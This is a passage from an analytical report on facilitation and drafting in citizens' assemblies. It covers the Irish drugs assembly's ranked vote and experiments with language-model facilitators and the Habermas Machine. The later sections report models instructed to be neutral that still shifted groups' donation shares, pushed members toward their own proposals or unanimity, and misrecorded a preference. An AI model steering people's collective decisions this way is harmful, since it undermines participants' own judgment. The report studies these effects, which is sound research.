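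A script also discourages facilitators from improvising opinions, and gives every table the same instructions. But if one of its questions is loaded, every table hears it. Members need a way to complain about a facilitator's opinions or a loaded question while the organizer can still replace the facilitator or reword the question. Complaints should preferably go to someone other than the organizer, who wrote the script and hired the facilitator.

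Equal treatment is harder to check because members rarely count how often the facilitator calls on each person, but recordings make such a count possible. In Scotland, the researchers gave the organizers feedback during the process, and requests for reasons rose from 7 per cent in the earlier, in-person weekends to 19 per cent in the later, online ones. Invitations to speak rose from about 50 per cent in the first weekend to 82 per cent in the last. The feedback may have helped, but by then members were also drafting recommendations, which required reasons.

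Observers can catch problems as they happen, but they also change what they observe. Global Assembly facilitators felt both supported and watched, and the observers' presence affected how they ran their groups and dealt with questions about the climate. A facilitator may be much more careful on the day an observer comes. If members consent, it is better to record every table and choose afterwards which recordings to check.

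A facilitator who stays silent or treats everyone equally can still affect the outcome. Rotating facilitators among groups limits each facilitator's influence on any one group, but it doesn't help if most of them share a habit, and quiet members may have to get used to a new person each time. Rotation also makes it harder to trace a result to a facilitator, unless the organizer records who ran each session and surveys members between sessions.

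A separate note-taker stops the facilitator from controlling the record. In Scotland most facilitators also took the notes, which made it harder to keep the discussion balanced. Each Global Assembly group had its own note-taker, and one facilitator described a sense of shared responsibility. But editors then combined the notes from all 20 groups into a draft declaration. Some facilitators hadn't known at the start what the editors would do. The groups could comment on the draft, which went through three revisions before members voted on it.

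## Drafting the options, the ballot and the final text

After the discussions, someone has to turn hundreds of notes into a few proposals that members can vote on. Whoever drafts the proposals can change the result without speaking to any members, and so can whoever decides how to count the votes. When an Irish assembly voted on cannabis in 2023, 36 members put legalisation first and 23 put a "comprehensive health-led" approach first, but the health-led approach won by one vote.

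### Who holds the pen

The Irish Citizens' Assembly on Drugs Use had 99 members of the public and a chair, Paul Reid, who had run the national health service. Parliament asked it how the state could reduce the harm caused by illegal drugs. Members met on six weekends between April and October 2023 and agreed on 36 recommendations.

A contractor supplied the facilitators and note-takers. The second volume of the Citizens' Assembly (2024) report summarises what members said at their tables, but lists only themes that came up at three or more tables. With this rule, nobody has to judge which ideas are good. But a new idea usually starts at one table, and the secretariat based the draft ballot on issues that had emerged as priorities. An idea missing from these lists therefore probably had less chance of reaching a vote.

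Merging similar ideas can also make them too vague. Suppose one group wants free buses, another wants cheaper fares for pensioners and a third wants more buses at night. An editor could combine these as "improve bus services", and nearly everyone would vote for it, but the council could then satisfy the recommendation without doing any of the three, for example by buying new seats. Keeping the ideas separate would give members a harder choice and probably produce smaller majorities.

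Lawyers and experts often do the next round of rewriting. The Irish secretariat usually writes a background paper on technically complex subjects, according to the one prepared for a September workshop on drug laws (Citizens' Assembly, 2023). The French climate convention had to produce text that the state could put into effect unchanged, while the Irish drafters left the main legal questions to parliament. Under their health-led option, possession would remain illegal, but the risk of a conviction would shrink or possibly disappear. A lawyer who settled how far the risk would fall would have taken that decision away from the members, but leaving it open let people who wanted quite different laws vote for the same option.

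The secretariat sent members draft ballot papers before the final weekend and revised them after detailed feedback. According to the first volume of the report by the Citizens’ Assembly (2024), members then settled the wording of every question at the meeting and could amend the explanatory text beneath it. This is a strong safeguard, but members were still editing options someone else had written.

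Options can disappear between drafts. The Citizens' Assembly's *Ballot Paper 2 (A) Options within the current legal framework*, an early draft, had four statements for members to accept or reject separately. One would have kept the current law. Two would have extended a caution scheme, which police can use for people caught with cannabis for the first time, to all drugs and to repeat offenders. The fourth would have had the courts send more people to health services. The final ballot had a single option to keep the current law, with a note that the caution scheme could expand. Members who wanted to extend the scheme could no longer vote for that change on its own.

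### One set of opinions, several results

Suppose 40 of 100 members prefer the status quo and 60 want change, but the 60 split 25, 20 and 15 among variants A, B and C. If each member votes for one of the four options, the status quo wins with 40 votes, although most members want change.

If members first vote on whether to change anything, change wins by 60 to 40. In a second vote on the variants, the 40 opponents can decide which one wins. If they all choose C because it changes the least, C gets 55 votes, even though it was the first choice of only 15 members. The organizer could restrict the second vote to supporters of change, but then 40 members would have no say in what the change should be.

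Reversing the order helps the status quo. Suppose members first choose among the variants, A wins, and they then vote between A and the status quo. A needs votes from 26 of the 35 members who preferred B or C. If 11 of them prefer the status quo to A, the status quo wins by 51 to 49.

On a ranked ballot, members number the options in order of preference. The counters eliminate the option with the fewest votes, pass each of its ballots to that voter's next choice, and repeat until one option has a majority or only two are left. C goes out first. If its 15 supporters put B second, B rises to 35 and overtakes A. B then beats the status quo by 60 to 40 if A's supporters also prefer B to the status quo. If C's supporters put A second, A wins in the same way.

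A ranked ballot therefore stops supporters of change from losing only because they are divided, as long as they also rank the other options for change. If A reached the last count but 21 of the 35 supporters of B and C had marked only one choice, the status quo would win by 40 to 39.

### The Irish vote on cannabis

The Irish assembly combined a first vote on change with ranked ballots. On Saturday 21 October, 74 of 87 members voted against keeping the current approach to possession for all drugs. In the next vote, 51 of 87 preferred different approaches for different drugs to a single approach for all of them. Members then ranked five options separately for cannabis, psychedelics, cocaine and all other drugs:

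- keep the current law
- limited health diversion, in which the police could send first-time offenders to a short health session instead of court
- a comprehensive health-led approach, with wider use of health referrals and little or no risk of a conviction
- tolerance, in which the police would confiscate the drugs and do nothing else
- legalisation and regulation

The Citizens’ Assembly published every count. The table shows the 86 valid ballots on cannabis.

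| Option | First preferences | Diversion eliminated | Tolerance eliminated | Current law eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legalisation | 36 | 36 | 38 | 38 |
| Comprehensive health-led | 23 | 25 | 32 | 39 |
| Current law | 10 | 13 | 13 | – |
| Tolerance | 9 | 9 | – | – |
| Limited health diversion | 8 | – | – | – |
| No further preference | – | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The counting method decided the result. If members had voted only for their first choice, legalisation would have won by 36 to 23. Another early draft, the Citizens' Assembly's *Ballot Paper 2 (Part D)*, presented tolerance as a separate statement to vote on. If the assembly had used that format for every option, legalisation and the health-led approach could both have passed or both have failed.

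An organizer who wanted legalisation would therefore have had a reason to prefer a single vote, and an opponent would have had a reason to prefer ranking. But there were good reasons to use ranking whatever outcome an organizer wanted. Irish elections use it, and 50 of the 86 members put something other than legalisation first, so it would have been hard to call legalisation the assembly's view if it had won with 36 votes.

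The health-led approach had a weak mandate too. It finished with 39 votes, five short of a majority of the valid ballots. With the 75 to 80 per cent threshold that DemocracyNext recommends, the assembly would have made no recommendation on cannabis.

### The complaints and the replies

Some members distrusted the process before they voted. KFM's *Citizens Assembly to vote on drug use recommendations this weekend* quotes one who called it a "managed Assembly with a predecided outcome". Reid told members to ignore commentary from outside the room, according to Newstalk's *Citizens’ Assembly vote to introduce hybrid model approach to drug use* (2023), but that barely addressed criticism from the members themselves.

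The explanatory notes on the ballot give little support to the idea that the secretariat wanted legalisation to lose. For that option, they listed safer products, an end to the fear of arrest, new tax revenue and possible jobs, but no health risks. However, "comprehensive health-led" is a flattering name, which may have made people reluctant to vote against that option.

After the vote, one member complained that nobody had explained the ranking properly and that several people had marked only one option. The Journal's *'There is no time to waste'* reports that Reid and his colleagues rejected the complaint because every Irish election uses the same system. The agenda of the Citizens' Assembly (2023) shows that an electoral specialist had also explained the voting that morning.

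Legalisation would probably have lost even if every ballot had been complete. It needed only two more votes, and nine ballots showed no preference between the last two options, but all nine came from members who had put either diversion or the current law first. When the current law was eliminated, seven of its 13 ballots went to the health-led approach and none to legalisation. Full rankings from all nine members would most likely have widened the gap.

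A more serious complaint is that members were confused about what the options meant. Kerry Anne Lawless, a member, said on social media that more than 15 others were confused about them. Hot Press (2023) reports that she and others asked Reid to rerun the ballot and that, by her account, he wasn't interested in even putting the request to the members. If a single member had ranked the health-led approach above legalisation by mistake, correcting it would have reversed the result. Comparing the ballot with an Irish election doesn't answer this complaint, because a voter can know how to rank options without understanding what they mean. The health-led option was particularly vague. The Journal points out that it could mean anything from sending cannabis users to health services a few times before prosecuting them to abolishing prison sentences for drug use.

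There were still good reasons not to rerun the vote. Members already knew the result, so a second ballot would have given the losing side another chance and put pressure on anyone whose vote might change. The chair could have avoided these problems by asking members, before anyone opened the ballot boxes, whether they had understood the options and wanted to vote again.

### Writing up a close result

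Whoever writes a final report can describe the same ballots in several ways. Crainn, a group that campaigns for drug reform, argues in its *Statement on the Citizens’ Assembly* (2023) that most first preferences were for legalising or decriminalising cannabis. It counts legalisation and tolerance together, which gives 45 votes, or 52 per cent of the valid ballots. An opponent of legalisation could reply that 50 members, or 58 per cent, ranked first an option that keeps possession illegal. A supporter of the health-led approach could add that 68 members, or 79 per cent, wanted to go further than diverting first-time offenders.

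All three statements are true. Crainn's grouping is the least convincing as an argument for legalisation, since the health-led approach was the next available choice for seven of the nine supporters of tolerance. But it shows that many members wanted cannabis users to face neither punishment nor a compulsory talk about health.

On the Sunday, members passed a motion that the report should reflect "the tightness" of the cannabis vote, according to The Irish Times' *Funding to residential drug treatment should increase as alternative to custody* (2023). The chair's foreword mentions the one-vote margin, and the executive summary calls the result narrow. But Recommendation 17 calls for a health-led response to "possession of drugs for personal use" without distinguishing between drugs or mentioning the close vote. This is accurate, since the health-led approach won all four votes, but the margins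 were very different. For cocaine, it beat the current law by 56 to 22 on the last count. A minister who reads only the recommendations would not know that the assembly was almost evenly divided on cannabis, and the detailed counts are in a separate volume.

The explanatory text also changed slightly. According to the ballot notes, a health-led approach would minimise or perhaps remove the possibility of a conviction. In the final recommendation, the same sentence begins more cautiously, with "Depending on how the legislation was designed". Members could amend these notes at the meeting, so they may have added the words themselves, but the two versions don't show who did.

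The assembly's remit kept the medical use of cannabis and psilocybin out of the text. The Citizens’ Assembly's *Ballot Paper 9 Pathways for submissions*, also a draft, treats the subject as out of scope and proposes forwarding the public's submissions on it to a parliamentary committee. This is sensible because it preserves the submissions without implying that members had discussed them.

### Drafting in advance, and polls without a joint text

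Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, used both main ways of producing options. Members voted mostly on policies that expert advisers had drafted in advance, and towards the end they also voted on recommendations of their own. Experts can write options that are workable and clearly different from one another, which helps when members have only a few hours for a subject. Members' own proposals are more likely to include ideas the experts had not considered, but they often overlap or leave out the costs.

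Levels of support are a poor basis for comparing options drafted by experts with options written by members. Experts often draft competing options so that members have to choose, which means some must get little support. Members mostly propose things they expect others to like. A fair test would give two groups the same subject and evidence, and have one vote on prepared options while the other writes its own.

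A deliberative poll prevents editors from softening a recommendation and factions from dominating the drafting, but it gives the drafters' power to whoever writes the questionnaire. If the Irish assembly had been a deliberative poll, members might have been asked whether possessing cannabis should stay illegal and, separately, whether the state should treat drug use mainly as a health issue. Judging by the first preferences, clear majorities would probably have said yes to both, and a campaigner on either side could have quoted one result without the other.

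### Safeguards for the last stage

Members should approve the wording line by line, and they need enough time to do it. The Irish assembly finished and voted on six ballot papers in one weekend. Settling the options at an earlier meeting would have given members time to compare what they thought each option meant, and to split the health-led option if they disagreed.

Every new draft should show what has changed, who changed it and why. This is easy with ordinary word-processing software, and it matters most when lawyers or the secretariat edit the text after members have gone home. Drafters should also keep a list of the ideas they merged or dropped, so that the members who proposed them can ask to have them restored. The same record would be useful if a language model wrote the first draft.

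The organizer should fix the voting rules before anyone knows the options, including what happens if no option gets a majority. Otherwise, whoever chooses between a single vote and a ranked ballot may be able to guess which option each method would favour. A practice vote on something harmless, such as the lunch menu, would show whether everyone knows how to rank options.

Members on the losing side should be able to add a minority report in their own words. In Ireland, the 38 who preferred legalisation could have explained their reasons below Recommendation 17. A government that dislikes a recommendation can quote the dissenters against it, but after a vote of 39 to 38, omitting the minority report gives a less accurate account of what the assembly thought. The report should at least print the vote count next to each recommendation.

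## Language models and automated systems as facilitators

Software can now do many of the jobs of facilitators, note-takers and drafters. A program that manages the queue of speakers affects who speaks. One that joins the discussion to summarize and ask questions also affects which ideas the group hears again, and one that drafts the text members vote on chooses the words they accept or reject. A good result for one of these jobs is therefore weak evidence about the others.

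### Managing the queue

Since 2018, Fishkin and colleagues at Stanford University have run deliberations on a video platform that has no human moderators. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes how the platform works. More than 30,000 people had used the platform by the end of 2025, including the participants in the 2021 climate poll.

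Members meet in groups of about 8 to 15 and join a queue to speak. The software cuts off long turns and privately prompts people who have been quiet. The group follows an on-screen agenda through the proposals and the arguments about each one, and members vote anonymously on procedural matters. Software flags abusive language, and members can report problems to a human supervisor.

The platform follows Stanford's guidelines for human moderators, so it gives no opinions or summaries and does not correct false statements. If a member quoted a false figure, it would go uncorrected unless another member challenged it or the agenda happened to show the right one.

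In early tests, the developers found a preference for a queue everyone could see over a weighted one that divided time slightly more equally but was harder to follow. This trade seems reasonable because members can check a visible queue themselves.

Besides prompting people to speak, the nudges can suggest whichever argument on the agenda the group has discussed least. The software uses only arguments that the organizers have vetted, but this gives whoever wrote the agenda some influence over what members say as well as what they read. The nudges are private, so the rest of the group can't tell when a speaker is following a suggestion. The platform records every nudge, and organizers could publish these records, so that people could check the nudges more easily than they can check a human facilitator's nods and glances.

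Newer software groups similar questions from different rooms so that experts can answer them minutes later. This saves time, but it also helps determine what the experts talk about.

### The Finnish Citizens' Parliament

The best evidence on automated moderation comes from a Finnish deliberative poll in November 2023. The organizers invited a random sample of 30,000 people, and 671 took part. They discussed four citizens' initiatives, two on drug policy and two on fuel prices and taxes, in groups of about ten. *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?* (Herne and Grönlund) compares three randomly assigned formats: in person with human moderators, on Zoom with human moderators, and on the Stanford platform with automated moderation.

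Opinions moved in the same direction in all three formats. Support rose for legalising cannabis and permitting drug use on a trial basis, and fell for easing fuel tax and removing the excise duty on diesel, according to Lovio's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens’ Parliament*, an article for Sitra, a Finnish public fund that helped organize the event. Herne and Grönlund found slight differences in how far opinions moved, but concluded that the format had not affected the outcome. Automated moderation was considerably cheaper.

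All three formats had the same briefing materials, rules and access to experts, so the experiment tests only the moderation. The test is fairly easy to pass, since in the American experiments how much neutral moderators intervened made no difference on average. The Finnish experiment had no groups without moderation, so perhaps neither the human moderators nor the software had much influence. With roughly 220 people in each format, small differences could also have gone unnoticed.

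A second randomized trial, held in Nepal in 2025, compared the platform with in-person discussion of agricultural policy. The online groups had only audio. Gelauff and colleagues report that the Finnish findings mostly held up there, despite more technical difficulties.

This is fairly strong evidence that, in a deliberative poll with a good briefing, software can replace a neutral moderator without changing the result much. It doesn't show what would happen if the software joined in the discussion.

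### Language models that join the discussion

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), all from Google DeepMind, tested this with real money in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*. They had groups of three discuss how to divide donations among charities. They report 879 participants, counting a few people twice.

Each group completed three rounds, with three different charities in each. Members divided a budget privately, discussed it in a text chat for up to five minutes, then divided it again privately. The researchers donated $7,200 according to these final answers, giving more weight to groups that agreed more closely.

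The first experiment, with 68 groups, compared three small, fast models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. Their only instruction was to help the group agree on an exact split. The second, with 225 groups, compared two versions of Gemini as facilitator against having no facilitator. One version summarized the discussion. The other looked for problems, such as a member who hardly spoke or an agreement without reasons, and usually responded with a question. Every group had all three conditions, in random order.

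| Second experiment | No facilitator | Summarizing version | Problem-spotting version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in agreement (0–100 scale) | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Members' messages per discussion | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality in number of messages (variance) | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Change in share for the Global Fund for Women | – | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |

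Neither version of the Gemini facilitator significantly increased agreement. There was little room for improvement, since more than half of the groups without a facilitator ended in complete agreement. But the facilitators affected where the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less when Gemini looked for problems and 3.8 points less when it summarized. With three charities in each round, the average share was a third, so 5.5 points is about a sixth of an average share.

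Parisi and colleagues also report that Gemini increased the share for an animal welfare charity in the first experiment. This evidence is weaker because every group in that experiment had a facilitator, so the comparison apparently relies on groups from the second experiment, which had different members.

### How the models may have shifted the money

After reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that the models often repeated unusual proposals, which made them more prominent and perhaps more respectable. In one discussion, all three members preferred two animal charities to one that houses orphans. One member had given the orphans 20 per cent, and another had given them nothing but was willing to change. Gemini's summary mentioned both splits and pointed out that the second could leave the orphans with nothing. The first member then offered to accept the second split. Gemini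 formally proposed giving the orphans nothing, though it also asked whether anyone wanted to argue for a small share. Nobody did, and everyone agreed to the proposal. The group might well have reached the same decision without Gemini, but Gemini had turned one member's tentative preference into a formal proposal.

Repetition can't be the whole explanation. Repeating unusual proposals could raise or lower a charity's share, so repetition doesn't explain why the Global Fund for Women lost money under both versions. The version that mostly asked questions also had a larger effect than the one that mostly summarized.

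The transcripts contain other kinds of influence too. In one, GPT-5 mini opened with three possible splits of its own, labelled A, B and C, and two of the three members then answered with a letter. Later it misread one of them as wanting to give 40 per cent to a rainforest charity instead of 20, which raised the rainforest's share in the model's final proposal from 14 to 21 per cent. Members entered their own final answers, so the mistake didn't go straight into the result. It would have if the model had kept the record, as the discussion leaders did in São Tomé.

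The models also wrote a lot. In the first experiment, Gemini wrote an average of 539 words per discussion, while the three members together wrote 116. Members had to read this in five minutes, which left less time for their own arguments.

### Feeling included

Most participants in the second experiment preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. But members' shares of the messages were no more equal with one. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion".

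That claim is a little too strong. Counting messages is a crude way to measure inclusion, because someone who writes only once may feel included if the facilitator takes up their point. The illusion is also less widespread than the phrase implies. Immediately after each discussion, participants felt no more heard with a facilitator than without one. The claims about inclusion come from comments participants made at the end to explain which condition they had preferred.

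Still, an organizer shouldn't use satisfaction surveys to show that a model is fair. Participants liked the facilitators in the same conditions where the money shifted, and they couldn't know what their group would have decided without a facilitator.

### How much weight the charity experiment can bear

The analysis of individual charities was exploratory. With nine charities and two versions of the facilitator, there were 18 chances to find a difference. The reported p-value for the Global Fund for Women is below 0.001, which would still be significant after correcting for 18 tests. But three people who have just agreed on a split give nearly the same answer. If the calculation treated their answers as independent, it made the result look more certain than it was.

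Five minutes of anonymous chat is also very different from a weekend of deliberation. People who have read a briefing and questioned experts may be harder to influence, but a model would have many more opportunities to influence them over a weekend.

Parisi and colleagues used no human facilitators, so a person might have shifted the money just as much. The Yale experiment doesn't provide the missing comparison, because its moderators openly argued for an option and it measured votes, not shares of a budget. The charity experiment shows that a model instructed to be neutral can probably still affect a decision, but not whether it does so more than a human facilitator.

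### Tasks with a correct answer

Nobody can say what the right donation to the Global Fund for Women is, but two other experiments used tasks with a best option, so researchers could tell whether a facilitator improved the decision. Each member had some information that the others lacked, and the group could reliably find the best option only if members shared what they knew.

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three chose between candidates for a university job. Each group had ten ratings per candidate, four that everyone saw and two more that each member saw privately. The best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, but each member's own information pointed to a different person.

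The facilitator was GPT-5, which had no access to the ratings. After new messages, it scored how useful it would be to summarize, to nudge a quiet member or to argue for an alternative. It intervened only if one of these scored above 70 out of 100. In some groups everyone saw its messages, while in others each member had a private facilitator.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) had 281 groups of five choose a city to host a sporting event. They tested an older model, GPT-4o, as a facilitator that sent a message every 90 seconds. They also tested human facilitators and a single reminder to share information.

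| Experiment | Facilitation | Groups | Chose the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Córdova and colleagues | None | 46 | 33% |
| Córdova and colleagues | Model, private messages | 46 | 57% |
| Córdova and colleagues | Model, messages to the group | 46 | 57% |
| Alsobay and colleagues | None | 70 | 31% |
| Alsobay and colleagues | One reminder | 71 | 21% |
| Alsobay and colleagues | Human | 70 | 30% |
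| Alsobay and colleagues | Model | 70 | 23% |

In the hiring task, the model raised the share of correct decisions from 33 to 57 per cent. Part of this gain may come from how Córdova and colleagues scored the groups. They counted a decision as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some groups may have gone from two correct votes to three because the last member gave in. Pressure on the last dissenter is harmless when the majority is right, but it is a fault in a mini-public, where there may be no right answer.

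Information sharing also improved, but by less. When the model wrote to the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without a facilitator. With private messages they revealed 1.9, an increase that could be due to chance, yet these groups made just as many correct decisions.

In the city task, groups facilitated by the model shared about three more of the 30 possible facts than groups with no facilitator, but they didn't choose better. The differences between the four conditions could easily be due to chance. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the model's effect, compared with no facilitation, runs from a loss of 23 points to a gain of 6, so the model almost certainly didn't produce an improvement as large as the 24 points in the hiring task.

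The difference could have several causes. GPT-5 is a stronger model, and it waited for a suitable moment instead of writing on a schedule. It also argued for alternatives, which may matter in the city task, where everyone's own information favoured the same wrong city. But the group sizes and tasks also differed, and neither experiment tested these features separately.

### Models compared with human facilitators

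Alsobay and colleagues gave the human facilitators and the model the same core instructions, so the two can be compared directly. Groups facilitated by the model shared about 2.5 more facts than groups with human facilitators. All five members contributed at least one new fact in 61 per cent of the groups facilitated by the model, 47 per cent of those with human facilitators and 39 per cent of those without a facilitator.

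The model seems to have managed this partly by calling on people. In an average discussion, 68 per cent of its messages addressed a member directly, compared with 25 per cent of the human facilitators' messages. Some members were glad of the reminder, and others felt singled out. Participants rated the model better at drawing out and summarizing information, but more distracting. Its messages averaged 79 words, compared with nine for a human facilitator's.

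The human facilitators were recruited online and had no particular training. The experiment therefore shows that a model can outperform an amateur at getting people to share information, but not how either would compare with a professional experienced in running citizens' juries.

These results also qualify the "illusion of inclusion". Whether each member has contributed something new is a better test of inclusion than the number of messages, and by that test the model probably did make discussions more inclusive. This could be valuable in a mini-public, where a quiet member may be the only one who knows that a bus stop is too far away for disabled residents.

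Having a model argue for alternatives is riskier in a mini-public than in a hiring task. The hiring task has a correct answer, so almost anything that delays a hasty agreement is useful. When members of a mini-public disagree about values, the model has to choose which alternative to defend, so it should keep to positions from the briefing, as a human facilitator should.

### Drafting a group statement

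The best-known drafting system is the "Habermas Machine", which Google DeepMind presented in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, members of the team describe how it works:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
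2. A language model drafts a number of possible group statements.
3. A second model uses each member's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines these predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the leading drafts to the members, who rank them themselves.
5. Members criticise the winning statement in writing, the system drafts revised versions, and the members rank those.

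This takes about 15 minutes per question. Members never talk to one another, so the system is closer to a drafting secretariat than a facilitator. Members may be more candid this way, but they lose the chance to build trust or ask each other what they mean.

According to Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, the experiments took place in 2023 with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Slightly more than 56 per cent of participants preferred the system's statements to those by people acting as mediators. The lead is modest, and Tessler and colleagues consider speed and scale more important than beating human mediators. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The team obtained similar results with a demographically representative British sample, so the findings are less likely to depend on who had signed up.

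The system's first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, while its revised statements gave the minority extra weight. But Sharoff notes that participants' own opinions tended to move towards the majority, so a minority could lose supporters even as its views gained space in the text.

### Predicted votes and missing drafts

The Habermas Machine's designers have to specify the rule for combining rankings, so outsiders can examine it or propose another that gives minorities more weight. A human drafter makes similar judgments without writing them down.

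The ballots in its internal election are less reliable because they are predictions. If the second model predicts a fluent writer's preferences more accurately than those of someone who writes in a dialect, the fluent writer's preferences will have more influence on which drafts the members see. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest showing members the predictions so they can correct them. This would be a useful safeguard, though members may not have the patience to check the predicted ranking of many similar paragraphs.

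Even perfect predictions couldn't restore an idea missing from every draft. The 2024 system barred exact duplicates but did nothing else to ensure that the drafts varied. Members could raise a missing idea in their criticisms, but how it was included would still depend on the model. The Irish assembly on drugs had a similar problem when an option disappeared between two versions of the ballot.

Other critics object to the system's aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes Volpe's argument that designing a system to maximize consensus may conflict with deliberation itself. Volpe points out that Habermas did not want discussion organized around reaching consensus. Palomo Hernández adds that the training data, the target and the counting rule all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for.

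Like a human editor merging ideas, the model could produce a statement so vague that everyone agrees with it, such as "improve bus services", and still have done exactly what its designers asked. Tessler and colleagues report that the statements were informative in small groups, but warn that the same method might produce short, bland text in much larger ones.

They propose handling large numbers in stages. A thousand people could form 100 groups of ten, and the system would write a statement for each group, combine those statements ten at a time, and finally combine the ten results. Members could inspect the text at every stage. But suppose one person in each group holds the same unusual view, and all 100 statements leave it out because the other nine members disagree. The later stages would then omit a view held by a hundred people. Members should therefore be able to attach a dissent that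 the system carries forward unchanged.

### Whether people will accept it

People who have tried these systems often like them, but an organizer first has to persuade people to attend. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a February 2025 survey of 1,850 people in Germany. Each respondent read about six tasks in a deliberation, such as summarizing arguments or checking facts. The researchers randomly attributed three of the tasks to AI and three to humans.

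Respondents were slightly less willing to take part when AI did the task (by about 0.15 standard deviations), and they expected the deliberation to be slightly worse (by about 0.22). They were especially wary of AI that summarized or combined opinions, which many researchers consider its most promising use. Respondents were about as happy with AI as with humans for checking facts.

The survey respondents judged short descriptions rather than their own experience. This probably explains part of the contrast with the experiments, because participants in the city task also tended to prefer whichever kind of facilitation they had just had. But people invited to a mini-public, like the survey respondents, must decide whether to accept before they have tried the facilitation.

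People who saw large benefits and few risks in AI were about as willing to join an AI-run deliberation as a human-run one, so the lower average willingness came mainly from those who distrust AI. If they stay away, quotas for age and education won't correct for their absence. This may not matter much for a question about buses, but a panel on how to regulate AI would lose some of the people most likely to want strict rules. An organizer could ask volunteers for their views on AI and set quotas for those views, or offer human-run groups to those who prefer them.

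In spring 2026, Jäske, Kulha and colleagues at the University of Turku ran an experiment in which about 400 students discussed the use of AI in higher education. The researchers independently varied whether AI helped the students learn about the subject and whether it helped combine their views, which may help separate the effects of these two uses. The conference abstract, *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, gives no results.

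## One model in every group or a different person in each

If 20 people each run one table of a mini-public, some of their biases will cancel out. An organizer who puts the same language model at every table loses this protection. The model may well be fairer than most people, but any bias it has will push every group in the same direction, and comparing the tables won't reveal it.

### The same bias in different directions

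*The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu, 2007) interprets its São Tomé results with a simple model. The model predicts R², the share of the variation in groups' answers that the leader's identity explains. A group chooses between two options and, left to itself, would choose option 1 with probability q. A share α of the leaders favour option 1, and the rest favour option 2. Leaders accept a choice they like and, with probability β, reverse one they dislike.

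A group whose leader favours option 1 can end up with it in two ways. Either the group would have chosen it anyway (probability q), or the group prefers option 2 and the leader reverses this (probability (1 − q)β). Together these come to q(1 − β) + β. A group whose leader favours option 2 ends up with option 1 only if the group chooses it and the leader lets the choice stand, which has probability q(1 − β). Weighting the two kinds of leader by α and 1 − α gives the overall share of groups that end up with option 1:

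p = q(1 − β) + αβ

The two kinds of leader produce results that differ by β. A number that takes one of two values β apart, with probabilities α and 1 − α, has a variance of α(1 − α)β². The total variance of a choice between two options is p(1 − p). Dividing one by the other gives the share of the variation that the leader's identity explains:

R² = α(1 − α)β² / [p(1 − p)]

Suppose 50 of 100 groups would choose option 1 on their own (q = 0.5), and leaders reverse 40 per cent of the choices they dislike (β = 0.4). If the leaders are evenly split, 25 of the groups that prefer option 1 have a leader who opposes it, and 10 of those groups are overruled. Leaders who oppose option 2 also overrule 10 of the groups that prefer it. Each option still ends up with 50 groups, but R² is 0.16, so researchers who compare the leaders may be able to detect their influence.

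Now suppose one language model runs all the groups and always favours option 1. It also overrules 20 groups, but all 20 preferred option 2, so option 1 wins by 70 to 30. The usual test can't detect this 20-point shift, because R² is 0 when there is only one leader.

| Leaders who favour option 1 | Groups overruled | Groups ending with option 1 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 of 100 | 50% | 0.16 |
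| 75% | 20 of 100 | 60% | 0.13 |
| 90% | 20 of 100 | 66% | 0.06 |
| 100% | 20 of 100 | 70% | 0 |

Human facilitators who nearly all favour the same option are therefore almost as bad as a single model. If 90 per cent favour option 1, the result moves by 16 points, but R² is only 0.06, which would be hard to tell from chance.

A β of 0.4 is plausible for São Tomé. When groups and leaders are both evenly split, R² equals β². R² exceeded one third on many questions in the experiment, and a value of one third would mean that leaders reversed 58 per cent of the choices they disliked. Allowing for the part of R² that comes from chance lowers that figure to about 29 per cent. A model instructed to stay neutral might have a much smaller β, but even a β of 0.1 would move the result by 5 points, which matters in a close vote.

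### Why more facilitators may not help

Most facilitators' biases are partly correlated. Suppose each facilitator shifts their group's average opinion up or down by some number of points, with a standard deviation of σ. The correlation between any two facilitators' biases is ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

With m facilitators, the variance of the sum of their biases is mσ² plus ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average bias:

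σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

Adding facilitators shrinks idiosyncratic bias, which differs from one facilitator to the next and contributes (1 − ρ)/m, but not common bias, which they all share and which contributes ρ. Comparing facilitators can only detect how far they differ from one another, and those differences have a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ). The table shows all of these in points, for σ = 6.

| Correlation (ρ) | Typical bias in the overall result, 20 facilitators | Same, 100 facilitators | Typical differences between facilitators |
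|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |

If the correlation between facilitators' biases is 0.3, the 20 facilitators reduce the typical bias about as much as three independent ones would. Hiring 80 more would reduce it by only another 0.2 points.

The formula also shows when a single model would be the better choice. If the biases of 20 human facilitators have a correlation of 0.3, one model does less harm than they do when its typical bias is under 3.5 points, a little more than half the typical person's. If the human biases are uncorrelated, the model's typical bias must be under 1.3 points, which is much harder to achieve.

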